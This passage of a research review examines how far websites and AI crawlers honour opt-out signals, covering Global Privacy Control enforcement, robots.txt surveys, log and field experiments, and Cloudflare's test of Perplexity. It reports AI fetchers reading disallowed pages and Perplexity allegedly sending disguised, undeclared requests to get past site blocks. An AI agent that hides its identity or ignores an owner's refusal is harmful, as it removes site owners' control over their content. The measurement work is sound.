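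*Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues, 2026) attributes both failures to a lack of enforcement. *Websites' Global Privacy Control Compliance at Scale and over Time* (Hausladen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adds that P3P was complex. Complexity can't be the whole explanation, because the advertising industry later adopted a complex signal of its own, the Transparency and Consent Framework, which records a user's consent separately for each purpose and company. Hils and colleagues found that more than 600 advertising vendors had adopted it by October 2020. Recorded consent helped those vendors comply with European privacy law, while refusals threatened their income. The vendors adopted a signal because they wanted the consent it could record, much as the obedience condition would predict.

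### Global Privacy Control

Global Privacy Control (GPC), published as a draft in October 2020, is technically close to Do Not Track. The browser adds "Sec-GPC: 1" to each request and sets a value that scripts on the page can read. The main difference is legal. The California Consumer Privacy Act gives residents the right to stop businesses from selling or sharing their personal information, and under its regulations a business "shall treat the opt-out preference signal as a valid request" to stop. Zimmeck, Goldberg and colleagues (2026) presented that text to California's privacy regulator in August, in *An Overview of the History, Laws, and Technology Behind Opt-out Preference Signals*.

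The legal duty did not produce quick results. In February 2021, Hils and colleagues found GPC on six of the 100,000 most popular websites. California imposed its first penalty in August 2022, when the cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million for ignoring the signal, a figure from Pixel Envy's *WebXRay Audit Finds Opt-Out Tracking Requests Are Not Honoured*. The next case that Zimmeck and colleagues list, against the publisher Healthline Media, came almost three years later, in July 2025. *Can the GPC standard eliminate consent banners in the EU?* (2025) cites the state's announcement of that $1.55 million settlement, then the largest under the act.

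Enforcement then picked up. Goodwin's *Multistate Privacy Enforcement Sweep Puts Global Privacy Control in the Spotlight* (2025) describes a joint investigation by California, Colorado and Connecticut. California brought GPC cases against the retailer Tractor Supply in September 2025, Disney in February 2026 and PlayOn Sports in March. Disney paid $2.75 million. In November the vehicle maker Polaris settled for $910,986. De La Torre (2026) writes in *CalPrivacy's Polaris Enforcement* that the case covered ignored browser signals and a "Decline All" button that set off a Meta tracking pixel, an invisible image that reports a visit. The regulator also fined FedEx nearly $3 million that month on a broader claim. According to Law360's *FedEx Hit With $3M Calif. Privacy Fine Over Ad Tracking*, FedEx allegedly shared visitors' data with advertisers without telling the visitors or letting them opt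 out.

### Compliance before and after enforcement

Researchers can test a site by visiting it with GPC switched on and reading the codes that record the visitor's privacy choice for advertisers. In August 2022, the month of the Sephora settlement, an earlier study cited by Hausladen and colleagues found that 12% of sites respected the signal. Hausladen and colleagues crawled 11,708 sites and looked at those that appeared to sell or share data and had at least one of four such codes. A site complied if all its codes showed the opt-out. The compliance rate was 44% in December 2023, 43% in February 2024 and 45% in April.

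In *One String to Rule Them All*, Aziz and Wilson (2026) repeated the exercise from Californian internet addresses in August 2025. Of the 1,310 sites with an older advertising-industry code, 46.6% set it to opt-out, as did 47.2% of the 1,092 sites with its replacement. An earlier study had put the replacement's figure at 15% in April 2024.

Compliance appears to have jumped after the first penalty and then leveled off slightly below half, but the jump is hard to interpret because the studies chose different sites and defined compliance differently. For the older code alone, Aziz and Wilson cite previous estimates of 12.5%, 38% and 50%. An amended version of the act also took effect in January 2023, so the Sephora settlement wasn't the only change. *Two Steps Forward and One Step Back* (2023) avoids the problem of comparing different sites by following one set from November 2022 to November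 2023. The number of sites that posted a file announcing their support for GPC rose from 18 to 56, then stayed there for the last five months. That is a tiny number, and a site can post the file without honoring the signal.

Recording an opt-out does not always stop the tracking. Aziz and Wilson compared visits with and without an opt-out, testing GPC and two other opt-out methods. Only 5% to 7% of sites stopped loading tracking pixels altogether, while 57% to 64% loaded fewer and 29% to 38% loaded the same number or more. Even in the ordinary crawl, 82.7% of advertisers never received either industry code. *Intractable Cookie Crumbs* (2025) similarly found that GPC reduced persistent tracking cookies by only about 30% on average.

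Some of these failures are probably accidents. A web page loads in pieces, and Zimmeck and colleagues explain that an advertiser's code may run before the consent management software has loaded. Others look deliberate to webXray, an auditing company that alleged "industrial-scale noncompliance" in a report covered by The Markup's *Websites break California privacy law at industrial scale, survey finds* (2026). webXray has an interest in finding violations because it markets its tool to lawyers looking for them, but its conclusion is similar to the academic ones.

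The obedience condition may explain why compliance stalled. In April 2024, 1,946 of the sites that Hausladen and colleagues tested fell short. Zimmeck and colleagues list five enforcement cases as examples. If regulators had punished 50 of those sites, ten times as many, and fined each as much as Disney, the expected penalty would still be only about $71,000 per site, spread over several years. This crude estimate ignores legal costs and bad publicity, but a large publisher could easily earn more than that from targeted advertising. Hausladen and colleagues recommend going after big publishers first, since these publishers tend to use the same code on all their sites and one case can fix many.

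Do Not Track and GPC are about as close to a controlled comparison as web history offers, because the signals are nearly the same but their legal status differs. The comparison is still loose, since Do Not Track applied to tracking in general and GPC covers only sale and sharing. The two signals also reached browsers about a decade apart, and public concern about privacy may have grown in between. Advertising companies also differ from crawler operators, and European copyright reservations, which can give a site's own opt-out legal force, are a closer parallel to robots.txt.

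robots.txt is itself evidence against the idea that a signal without a law must fail. Search engines relied on it for decades with no statute behind it, presumably because they needed sites to keep letting them in. Law seems to matter most where an operator has no such need, and the Californian figures suggest that even then it can leave half the recipients out of line.

Since January 1, 2026, California has required websites to confirm to visitors that they honored a GPC opt-out, though Grigsby (2026), in *GPC Opt Out*, complains that many consent banners do this in the most confusing way possible. A visitor who gets this confirmation has a statement to hold the company to, which Do Not Track's users seldom had. From 2027, California will also require every browser to include the signal. Chrome added it only in 2026, according to *SoK*, so until recently many people couldn't send it without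 installing an extension.

A browser can attach GPC to every request it makes, but an AI agent may hand part of a task to other agents. Kochar and colleagues give the example of a travel booking in which the user's name and dates pass from the user's own agent to a travel agent, then to a hotel's agent and a booking system. The user usually knows only the first. The researchers built eight prototypes to show that a preference can travel with the data, but each program in the chain has to pass it on, and the last still has to honor it.

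## What server logs and operators' own policies show

Researchers can test how a website responds to GPC by visiting it, but to test whether a crawler obeys robots.txt, someone has to run a website and wait for the crawler to visit. Web servers usually log each request on its own line, with the time, the page, the visitor's network address and its user-agent string. Suppose the shop's log shows that a program identifying itself as GPTBot fetched /photos/cat.jpg while the shop's robots.txt disallowed /photos/ for GPTBot. Then either OpenAI's crawler broke the rule or another program used its name.

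Logs are private, whereas anyone can download a robots.txt file, and three studies from the 2000s worked from the files.

### Early surveys and the Internet Archive

Sun, Zhuang and Giles (2007), in *A Large-Scale Study of Robots.txt*, crawled 7,593 websites five times, including education, government and news sites. They assumed that "ethical robots" would follow the rules, and studied how site owners used them. Sun, Zhuang and colleagues (2007), in *Determining Bias to Search Engines from Robots.txt*, studied whether owners favored particular search engines. The worry was that a few popular search engines would get better access than newcomers and become even more dominant. A file favors a robot if it opens more directories to that robot than to robots in general. Among the files that treat a robot differently from others, the robot's score is the share that favor it.

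The finding caused wide discussion. In *A Larger Scale Study of Robots.txt*, Kolay, D'Alberto and colleagues at Yahoo, which ran a search engine, surveyed about six million sites to correct the shortcomings of the first attempt. All three papers describe what site owners wrote in their robots.txt files, so they can't be used to measure how often robots disobeyed.

The Internet Archive, a nonprofit library whose Wayback Machine keeps copies of old web pages, announced in 2017 that it planned to ignore robots.txt more widely. It had already stopped consulting the files on US government and military sites and had seen no problems. *Robots.txt meant for search engines don’t work well for web archives* (2017) gives two reasons. Site owners write robots.txt with search engines in mind and exclude duplicate pages and very large files, both of which an archive needs for a complete snapshot. The Archive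 also applied a site's current robots.txt to its old copies, so when a business closed and someone else took over its domain, a "Disallow" line from the new owner hid the old site's entire history. The Archive heard about such cases almost daily. Owners could still ask for removal by email.

The second reason doesn't support the whole policy. Several readers replied that the Archive could apply the file in force on the day of the crawl and disregard later ones, which would restore the lost sites without overriding any current owner. Other readers had reasons for limiting crawlers that were unrelated to search rankings. One ran a site on donated hardware and used robots.txt to keep crawlers off pages that took a lot of computing to generate, and another wanted his sites to be ephemeral. The blog inkdroid (2017) accepted that the Archive should hold governments to a particular standard, but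 pointed out that many publishers are not powerful, and urged it to keep "the idea of a contract between web publishers and the archive".

An owner who reads the announcement knows how the Archive will treat robots.txt, while most server owners don't know how most crawlers will treat it. But a line in robots.txt used to be enough, and now the owner has to know that the Archive exists and write to it. Customers of Archive-It, the Archive's service for institutions that build their own collections, can add a rule to ignore a site's robots.txt when they can't contact its owner.

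Kahle, the Archive's founder, has since argued against giving robots.txt legal force. In *prevent robots.txt entries from becoming law*, he recalls an entry on the Library of Congress website that did not reflect the library's policy and that someone tried and failed to get removed. He thinks such entries are common. If he is right, ignoring an entry sometimes goes against nobody's wishes, but a crawler cannot tell when.

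### How many sites restrict AI visitors

AI training gave site owners a new reason to write rules. Longpre and colleagues measured the first jump in restrictions in 2024, using large collections of web text that developers train on. According to *terms.txt*, they found that restrictions on AI crawlers covered almost none of this text in April 2023. A year later, restrictions covered more than 5% of the text overall and more than a quarter of the text from the most actively maintained sites.

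*The Odyssey of robots.txt Governance*, a study by Cui, Zha and colleagues from the 2025 ACM computer security conference, examined robots.txt files collected from 582,281 popular domains in April 2024. Nearly 43,000 named at least one of 18 bots that the team linked to AI companies or their suppliers. Archived copies showed that half of the sites that added GPTBot after its launch did so within 27 days. For anthropic-ai, a name that Anthropic had not documented and that many site owners may not have known, the median was 209 days after a bot-tracking service first recorded it.

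More recent counts differ widely:

| Survey | Sites | Disallow GPTBot | Disallow OAI-SearchBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| AnswerIndex, November 2026 | 6,368 of the top 10,000, those with a readable file | 16.8% | 6.7% |
| Zyte, 2026 | 11,100 landing pages, 8,419 with a valid file | 8.4% | 2.9% |
| TollBit, spring 2025 | US sites in its network | 52.5% | Not given |

The first row comes from AnswerIndex's *llms.txt Adoption & AI Crawler Blocking Index* (2026), which originally reported that 25.2% of sites blocked GPTBot. It had counted 715 sites as blocking all crawlers because they answered the request for robots.txt with an error such as "403 Forbidden". Under the standard, a crawler treats those sites as having no rules. AnswerIndex corrected its figures four days later, which removed a third of the apparent blocking.

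The second row is from *State of Web Access 2026* by Zyte, which sells scraping tools. Zyte's article about the same research, *Four in 10 sites block AI bots with robots.txt*, has a far higher figure in its title, which must count something much broader than rules against GPTBot. The last row covers publishers that signed up with TollBit, a company that helps sites monitor and charge AI bots, so they presumably care more about AI bots than most site owners do.

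In both 2026 surveys, site owners disallow OpenAI's training crawler more than twice as often as its search crawler, which can send them visitors. Blocking AI crawlers may reduce a site's traffic. The trade site PPC Land cites Rutgers and Wharton research in which news publishers that blocked these crawlers lost about 7% of their weekly traffic within six weeks.

### Testing the models and ChatGPT's fetcher

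Some AI companies follow robots.txt and still get pages that a site's owner wanted to withhold. Cui and colleagues found 74 files with the line "Disallow: \*", which common software reads as permission to fetch everything. The owners should have written "Disallow: /". Another 1,583 domains blocked GPTBot from the whole site but gave full access to CCBot, which gathers pages for Common Crawl's archive. Of 98 sites whose terms of service forbid AI training, 43 fully disallowed GPTBot and 18 let in every AI bot. FineWeb, a public training dataset drawn from Common Crawl, held 197,151 pages from sites with terms like these.

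To look for actual disobedience, the team tested whether models had memorized text from sites that disallow AI crawlers. They gave each model a sentence from an article and asked it to produce the next one. They kept only sentences that Google found in at most one place, and counted a match when the output scored at least 0.83 on ROUGE-L, which measures how much two texts share the same words in the same order. Gemini 1.0 Pro reached that level on 112 of 1,796 sentences, Claude 3 Haiku on 95, GPT-4o mini on 65 and Cohere's Command-R on 33. These counts add up to 305, but the paper elsewhere gives a total of 382 for the same four models.

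These matches are weaker evidence than they look. For those four models, the prompt listed words from the real next sentence and required the model to use them, so a model could score well partly by putting the supplied words in order. The team checked its method for false matches and found none, but it ran that check on an open model that it could steer directly, without such a prompt. The sentences also date from before May 10, 2023, and OpenAI announced GPTBot that August, so a company could have copied them before any site had a line for its crawler to obey. Cui and colleagues themselves mention licensing deals and resold data as other ways a company could have obtained the text.

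Their server test is much more direct. They set up a website whose robots.txt barred ChatGPT-User, the fetcher that opens pages for people using ChatGPT, from one directory only. On March 28, 2025, they asked ChatGPT to summarize a page in that directory. The log shows two requests from ChatGPT-User in the same second, one for robots.txt and one for the forbidden page. OpenAI's documentation at the time said site owners could use robots.txt to opt out. This is only one logged visit, but it is hard to explain if ChatGPT-User was obeying robots.txt.

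The team also asked ChatGPT for current prices and rankings from five sites that disallowed ChatGPT-User, with 20 questions per site. Its accuracy ranged from 36% to 60%. Without those sites' logs, nobody can rule out that the answers came from a search index or another page. On the one site where the team tested four products, ChatGPT got 60% of the questions right and Perplexity 56%, while the products from Cohere and You.com got none right. These results are consistent with ChatGPT and Perplexity fetching pages live, though the other two may have been unable to fetch pages.

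### Fetches that a person asked for

OpenAI removed the wording about robots.txt compliance for ChatGPT-User from its documentation on December 9, 2025, PPC Land reports. OpenAI now states that robots.txt rules may not apply because a user initiates the visit. Perplexity says that Perplexity-User generally ignores the file for the same reason. Google extended its exemption for user-triggered fetchers to Google-Agent on March 20, 2026. Anthropic, by contrast, had stated in February that its training crawler, its search crawler and Claude-User all respect robots.txt.

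The argument for the exemption is that the assistant, like a browser, only opens a page that a person wants.

Publishers reply that they left the page open expecting a person to see it, along with the ads. *terms.txt* cites a Pew Research Center study of 68,879 Google searches in March 2025. People clicked an ordinary result in 8% of visits when an AI summary appeared and in 15% when none did, though Pew does not claim the summaries caused the difference. TollBit's *State of the Bots* (2025) adds that AI tools often read more pages than a person would to answer the same question, and that the site pays for the extra traffic.

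TollBit also tested how long assistants reuse a page after fetching it. Gemini reused its copy for 15 minutes and ChatGPT for 30 minutes, while Claude was still reusing its copy when the test ended more than 16 days later. An assistant that keeps a copy for days may use it to answer other people's requests, which would make it more like a small search index than a browser. Anthropic, whose assistant kept its copy longest, is also the company that promises to obey robots.txt when fetching pages.

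The browser comparison is most convincing when a user pastes in an address and asks for a summary. It is much less convincing when the user asks a general question and the software picks ten pages, because the user didn't request those particular pages. The operators' policies don't distinguish between these cases. Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity raises a related question about agents that shop.

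More sites are turning to technical barriers. In 2024, *Somesite I Used To Crawl* described blocking by services such as Cloudflare as an effective but little-used means of enforcement. TollBit reported that the number of sites blocking or redirecting AI bots rose 336% in the year to mid-2025. Since September 15, 2026, Cloudflare has by default blocked training crawlers and agents, including ChatGPT-User, from pages with ads on domains new to its service. It reasons that an ad is a sign that the owner wanted a person to see the page.

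### TollBit's bypass figures

TollBit publishes the most widely quoted numbers on bots ignoring robots.txt. It also sells a "bot paywall" and content controls, which are more attractive to publishers who think robots.txt has failed. Its *State of the Bots* (2026) covers the first half of the year and is subtitled "The Bad Bots".

Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT’s Fetch Bot* gives its headline result: on European sites, about 15% of identified AI page-fetchers reached URLs that the sites had disallowed. As worded, this is a share of fetchers and not of requests. A fetcher that opened one forbidden page would count the same as one that opened a million. TollBit's earlier figures count other things:

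| Period | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 3.3% | Requests by AI bots that bypassed robots.txt |
| Spring 2025 | 13.26% | The same |
| Late 2025 | About 30% | How often bots ignored robots.txt, on average |
| First half of 2026, Europe | About 15% | Identified page-fetchers that reached disallowed URLs |
| First half of 2026, Europe | Nearly half | Sites naming ChatGPT-User on which it reached disallowed pages |

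The late-2025 figure, up to 42% for ChatGPT-User, is from TechRadar's *AI bot web traffic is closing in on human usage, experts warn*. The last two rows have different denominators from the rest, so the column is not evidence that compliance improved by half in 2026.

The rise from 3.3% to 13.26% could have happened without any change in bots' behavior if site owners disallowed more pages. Suppose a bot never reads robots.txt and opens 1,000 pages a month. If owners disallow 33 of those pages, its bypass rate is 3.3%. If they later disallow 133, the rate rises to 13.3%. New rules probably explain only part of the actual rise, since Cui and colleagues found that the number of popular sites listing AI bots grew by about 17% between March 2024 and April 2025.

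TollBit counts any request for a disallowed URL as a bypass, whatever the operator's policy. That is the right measure for a site owner who wants to know whether a "Disallow" line works. But by 2026 OpenAI no longer promised that ChatGPT-User would obey these lines, so bypasses that year don't show that it broke a promise. A low count doesn't prove good behavior either, because few sites may disallow the agent in the first place. Only 9% of European sites in the report disallow Claude-User, compared with 26% in North America.

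The evidence for a difference between continents is weaker. Digiday's *European publishers are getting hit harder by AI bot scraping, report finds* describes a TollBit study of 3,906 publishers, 456 of them European. TollBit found that the median European site received four times as many AI scrapes as the median North American site, and that bots ignored the European site's rules nearly three times as often. Cloudflare and the bot-blocking company DataDome told Digiday that their data did not show the same gap in scraping. A year earlier, TollBit had found that European sites received 27% fewer AI requests than American ones, on average. A change in TollBit's customers could account for much of that reversal.

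### What the logs leave out

All of these figures cover bots that identify themselves. TollBit's 2025 report describes AI companies renting browsers in the cloud or paying third parties to fetch pages, partly because sites had begun to block named crawlers. Perplexity's Comet browser appears to send its requests from the user's own computer, with the same user-agent string as Chrome, so the agent's visit looks like the user's in a log. Digiday reports that many scrapers are indistinguishable from human visitors.

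Compliance could therefore appear to improve while getting worse, if the operators most willing to ignore rules stop identifying their bots. Requests from Perplexity's named bots fell by 19% in one quarter, and TollBit suggested, without proof, that disguised or third-party scrapers might be the reason. Unidentified traffic probably matters more for agents than for crawlers. Fortune (2026) cites an estimate by the security firm HUMAN that traffic from agents that click links and fill out forms grew by 7,851% in a year, compared with 597% for scrapers.

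False names cause the opposite error, because any program can call itself ChatGPT-User, and a log that records only the name will attribute its visits to OpenAI. Checking the network address against the operator's published list helps if the list is complete. TollBit saw about 45 million requests from a visitor named "Google" whose addresses were missing from Google's published ranges. A reverse lookup, which finds the domain name registered for an address, traced them to Google. Cui and colleagues saw the same name when they used Gemini's Deep Research feature on their test site. Google's documentation did not list it, so a site owner who had copied every documented name into robots.txt would have had no rule for it.

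The choice of sites also limits the evidence. TollBit's customers are mostly publishers, whose rules concern reading, and none of the surveys or log studies measures how often agents follow rules about buying or posting.

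## Field experiments with real crawlers

In log studies such as TollBit's, changes in site owners' rules are hard to separate from changes in bots' behavior. Researchers can avoid this problem by writing the robots.txt file themselves and watching which bots obey it.

### One site, three versions of the file

In early 2025, a team at Duke University analyzed about 3.9 million requests to 36 university websites. The visitors included 130 bots that gave a name in their user-agent strings. Some belonged to search engines or AI companies, and others to search engine optimization (SEO) firms, which help websites rank higher in search results. On one site, the team replaced robots.txt with three increasingly strict versions, keeping each in place for two weeks. The team also measured how often bots fetched the file on sites where it stayed the same.

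Each version asked for something different, so each needed its own compliance rate:

| Version | What it asked of bots | Compliance rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pause between requests | Share of a bot's requests that came after the full pause |
| 2 | Fetch pages from one part of the site only | Share of its requests that went to the permitted part |
| 3 | Fetch nothing | Share of its requests that were for robots.txt itself |

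Under the third version, a bot that fetches only robots.txt scores 100%, because crawlers may always read that file. A bot that fetches the file once and then fetches nine pages scores 10%.

Bots complied less as the rules became stricter. SEO bots complied most, search engine crawlers were among the least compliant, and AI assistants and AI data scrapers fell in between. AI search crawlers rarely fetched robots.txt.

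The SEO result makes sense if obedience depends on what an operator stands to lose, since these firms sell to website owners and risk losing customers if they annoy them. The search engine result is more surprising, because search engines have relied on robots.txt for decades. Google ignores "Crawl-delay", but that could lower a search engine's score only under the first version.

Some of the violations came from impostors using other bots' names. The team checked which network each request came from. If nearly all the requests under a bot's name came from one company's network and a handful came from elsewhere, the team treated the handful as possible fakes. Removing them made some bots appear more compliant. The method would mislabel requests from a company that crawls from several networks, and it would miss an impostor who rented servers on the same cloud service as the real bot.

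The experiment has two bigger problems than impostors. It changed the file on only one site, and a university's visitors may not resemble a newspaper's or a shop's. It also tested the versions one after another, so anything else that changed over those six weeks, such as an AI company starting a new round of data collection, could be mistaken for the effect of a stricter rule. Running the versions in a different order on a second site would have helped separate these effects.

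Some bots may also have been following an old copy of the file. The standard lets a crawler keep its copy for a day, which is only one-fourteenth of each period, but a bot that rereads the file once a week could follow the previous version for half of each period. Because each version was stricter than the one before, such a bot would fetch pages that the current version disallows and would appear to be ignoring the file.

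Some of the three rates are also easier to achieve by accident than others. A bot that never reads robots.txt might request one page a minute, with a fifth of those pages in the permitted part of the site. If the first version asks for a 30-second pause, this bot would score 100% under the first version, 20% under the second and 0% under the third, without changing its behavior. A decline across the three versions is therefore weak evidence that bots read strict rules and then disobey them. Comparing each bot's behavior before and after a rule appears is more informative.

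### Two websites built for the purpose

For *Somesite I Used To Crawl*, researchers at UC San Diego and the University of Chicago built two small websites and logged every request from September 2024 to March 2025. One site's robots.txt used an asterisk to disallow all crawlers, while the other's disallowed AI crawlers individually by name. The team linked to both sites from pages it controlled to help crawlers find them.

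Nine AI crawlers came without an invitation:

| What the crawler did | Crawlers |
|---|---|
| Obeyed robots.txt | Amazonbot, Applebot, CCBot, ClaudeBot, GPTBot, Meta-ExternalAgent, OAI-SearchBot |
| Read robots.txt and ignored it | Bytespider, from TikTok's owner ByteDance |
| Visited once without reading it | ChatGPT-User |

Of the seven crawlers that obeyed the file, six had operators that had promised in their documentation to respect it. Meta had made no such promise for Meta-ExternalAgent, and neither had ByteDance for Bytespider. ChatGPT-User did not obey the file, although OpenAI said at the time that it would. Its one visit was also odd because it is supposed to fetch pages only when a user asks, and the team hadn't asked. The request did come from OpenAI's network.

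This is good news for site owners, but it covers only a few crawlers. Three of the 24 names on the team's list are only robots.txt labels, with no crawler behind them. Twelve of the other 21, including PerplexityBot, never visited in six months, so the experiment doesn't show how they behave.

AI assistants usually fetch pages only in response to a question, so in November 2024 the team asked them to open its pages. The assistants built into ChatGPT and Meta's products both requested robots.txt first, found that it disallowed them, and stopped. Meta's assistant identified itself as FacebookExternalHit or Meta-ExternalAgent instead of its documented name, Meta-ExternalFetcher. Meta also seems to use those two names when collecting training data, so a site owner who wanted to allow the assistant but refuse training could not have done so by naming crawlers in robots.txt.

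The team then tested third-party apps from ChatGPT's app store, some of which fetch pages through their own companies' servers. It asked each of the 5,000 most popular apps to open a page and checked the server log to see which ones did. Merging apps that shared a domain or network address left 23 distinct crawlers. Only one fetched robots.txt and obeyed it. Another tried to fetch the file but had a bug, one skipped it most of the time, and the other 20 never requested it.

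To the user, all of this happens inside ChatGPT. But a site's rule against ChatGPT-User doesn't cover the app maker's crawler, which has a different name or none, and whose developer probably never thought about robots.txt. A bug in one crawler and no response to robots.txt from 20 others look more like neglect than defiance, though the owner's pages get crawled either way.

The evidence on ChatGPT's own fetcher conflicts. It obeyed in November 2024, disobeyed when Cui and colleagues tested it in March 2025, and obeyed again when Cloudflare tested it that August. OpenAI may have changed the software between tests, or ChatGPT may have more than one way of fetching a page. Cui and colleagues also disallowed only one directory, whereas the San Diego sites disallowed everything, so the fetcher may handle partial rules differently. There are too few logged visits to choose between these explanations,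 and OpenAI has since withdrawn its promise that the fetcher would obey.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

The headline finding from San Diego, that the big AI crawlers obey robots.txt, is compatible with the one from Duke, that bots obey it less as its rules become stricter.

The Duke team's sample of 130 bots included any that announced a name, from large search engines to obscure scrapers. The nine crawlers in the San Diego study came mostly from large companies with published policies and reputations to protect. If the Duke team had studied only those nine, its results would presumably have looked much better.

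The two teams also measured compliance differently. The San Diego team recorded only whether a crawler respected robots.txt. The Duke team calculated a percentage, so a bot that requested robots.txt 50 times and forbidden pages 50 times scored 50%, although most site owners would call it disobedient. The Duke team also changed the rules on a site that already had visitors, while the San Diego sites were new and kept the same rules throughout, so no crawler there could be following an older, more lenient version.

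How each study treated bots that never read robots.txt probably matters most. The San Diego team counted a crawler as failing to respect the file if it took pages without requesting it. Under the Duke measure, the same crawler could score high until the full ban. So some of the bots that seemed to violate strict rules may never have read them.

On that reading, the studies agree fairly well. Large AI companies' training crawlers mostly obeyed robots.txt, at least until early 2025. Most failures came from programs that don't check the file, including AI search crawlers in the Duke study and small companies' assistants in the San Diego study. Web agents use ordinary browsers, which don't check it either, so the San Diego assistants are a closer and more worrying precedent for them than training crawlers such as GPTBot.

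### Pages that reach a chatbot by another route

Even if a chatbot's crawler obeys a site's instructions, the chatbot may still get the page from somebody else and use it in answers. Seiden, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*, found a way to trace which crawler's copy a chatbot used. They built 20 websites about invented people and companies, and showed every visitor slightly different facts. One crawler might read that Alice comes from New York, another that she comes from Los Angeles. If a chatbot later says Los Angeles, the second crawler's copy must have reached it.

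A chatbot could also give the right city by chance, so the researchers drew each fact from at least a thousand possibilities and disregarded any match that rested on a single fact from a single site. After the sites had been online for two months, they questioned 22 chatbots and got usable answers from 18.

Ten of the 18 chatbots returned facts that the sites had shown only to the crawlers of Google, Bing or Brave, a smaller search engine. Some of these chatbots, such as Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini, belong to the company that runs the search engine. Claude, whose use of Brave was already public, returned facts shown to Brave's crawler. Perplexity and Alibaba's Qwen returned facts shown to Googlebot, though neither had disclosed such a source. Six chatbots returned facts shown to visitors that looked like ordinary browsers.

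A site that disallows ClaudeBot can therefore still appear in Claude's answers, even when ClaudeBot complies. To prevent that, the owner would also have to remove the site from the search engine's index, and few businesses can do without search traffic.

Seiden and colleagues next took ten of the sites offline and gave the other ten a robots.txt file that disallowed everything. They questioned the chatbots again one week and two weeks later. Twelve of the 18 chatbots still returned content from both groups. By the researchers' account, only DuckDuckGo's Duck.ai stopped in both cases.

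These results don't show that 12 chatbots broke the rule. The sites had been open for two months, and robots.txt has no instruction to delete copies made earlier. The researchers say they did not establish a violation, and they did not test sites that had a restrictive file from the start.

Old copies do not easily explain one pattern in their results. IBM's Granite, Meta's Llama and Amazon's Nova returned content from the sites that were online and disallowed, but nothing from the sites that were offline. A stored copy should have worked equally well for both. This suggests that the three chatbots fetched pages afresh despite the "Disallow" line. For Meta and Amazon, that fits poorly with their crawlers' good behavior in San Diego. But the two groups were different websites, and a chatbot might drop stored pages once a site stops responding. The sites' logs for those two weeks could show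 whether the chatbots fetched the pages.

### Cloudflare's test of Perplexity

*Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives*, by Corral, Singhal and colleagues, describes a test Cloudflare ran in August 2025. Cloudflare's customers had complained that Perplexity, an AI search company, could still read their pages after they had both disallowed its crawlers in robots.txt and blocked them. To rule out old copies of pages, Cloudflare bought several new domains that no search engine had indexed and nobody had publicized. Each had a robots.txt file that disallowed all bots and firewall rules that blocked Perplexity's two declared crawlers.

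Cloudflare then asked Perplexity about the domains and got detailed descriptions of their content. When the declared crawler was blocked, Cloudflare saw further requests that looked like an ordinary browser's and came from addresses Perplexity had not published. Across its network, Cloudflare attributed 3 to 6 million such requests a day to Perplexity, in addition to 20 to 25 million from the declared fetcher. When Cloudflare stopped the disguised requests too, Perplexity's answers became vaguer and drew on other websites.

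Cloudflare ran the same test on ChatGPT, whose fetcher read robots.txt and stopped. When Cloudflare removed the "Disallow" line and served a block page instead, the fetcher stopped again, and no requests followed from a different user agent. Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots and began blocking Perplexity's disguised traffic.

Perplexity rejected the accusation. Its *Agents or Bots?* (2025) contrasts the old bots, which indexed sites under rules the owners had set, with AI assistants that act for a user. According to iTnews' *Cloudflare and Perplexity slug it out over alleged AI bot block evasion*, the company said its assistant visits a site to get information it needs to answer a user's question, and that Cloudflare's systems can't tell such an assistant from a threat. Perplexity also disputed the numbers. PC Gamer's *Cloudflare calls out Perplexity for hiding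 crawling activity* reports the company's claim that the 3 to 6 million requests came from BrowserBase, which rents out cloud browsers, and that Perplexity accounted for fewer than 45,000 of BrowserBase's requests a day. Perplexity suggested that Cloudflare might instead have "needed a clever publicity moment".

Cloudflare had something to gain, since it sells bot blocking, recommends its own products in the post, and had launched a campaign on behalf of publishers a month earlier. It also doesn't say how many domains it tested or how many questions it asked. So the traffic estimate deserves some suspicion, especially since it depends on Cloudflare's own method of identifying a crawler that was trying to avoid detection.

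The test on the new domains is much harder to dismiss. If Perplexity is right about BrowserBase, the disguised traffic was perhaps a hundredth of what Cloudflare reported, but 45,000 requests a day is still enough to fetch a few test pages. Perplexity's answers also contained details that existed only on those pages. Fast Company Middle East points out that Perplexity did not deny bypassing robots.txt. The company defended the practice, arguing that a site that would show a page to a person should also show it to a bot acting for that person.

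That defense is strongest for robots.txt, since Cloudflare's testers asked about particular domains and Perplexity had disclosed that its fetcher was exempt. It is much weaker for the firewall, because the owner had blocked Perplexity by name and the disguised requests took away the owner's ability to refuse. Serving a user also doesn't require a false identity. A post on the blog Daring Fireball (2025) argues that Perplexity's reply implies Cloudflare doesn't understand modern assistants, even though ChatGPT is also a modern assistant and it stopped.

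Other people can repeat this kind of test cheaply. For *Do AI Assistants Actually Respect Your Robots.txt?*, the trade site Search Engine World gave twelve assistants private addresses and read its server logs. It called the usual advice that reputable AI companies respect robots.txt "mostly wrong". Twelve assistants on one site is a small sample, but even a few failures among well-known products matter to a site owner deciding whether to rely on a "Disallow" line.

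### Blocking, and who is able to use it

Website owners who don't trust robots.txt can have their server or a company like Cloudflare refuse requests from AI crawlers. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* measured how many do by visiting the 10,000 most popular websites in October 2024, first with an ordinary browser's user-agent string and then under two names associated with Anthropic's crawlers. A site that served the page to the browser but an error or a block page to the crawler was blocking the crawler by name.

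At least 1,433 sites, or 14%, did this. The true number is probably higher, because another 15% blocked the team's automated browser whatever user agent it sent, and the method can't detect blocks based on network addresses. Only 35 of the 1,433 also named those crawlers in robots.txt, so surveys that count "Disallow" lines miss most of the sites that block these crawlers.

Blocking by name can also miss some crawlers. Cloudflare's one-click option covered 17 AI user-agent names when the team tested it, but Cloudflare didn't publish the list, so customers couldn't know which crawlers it left out. Of the 1,875 popular Cloudflare sites whose setting the team could infer, 107 had turned the option on.

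A block also can't separate the uses of a crawler such as Googlebot, which collects pages for both search and AI. To stay in search but opt out of AI training, the site owner has to disallow Google-Extended, one of the labels with no crawler of its own, in robots.txt. The opt-out then depends on Google choosing to honor that line after it has collected the page.

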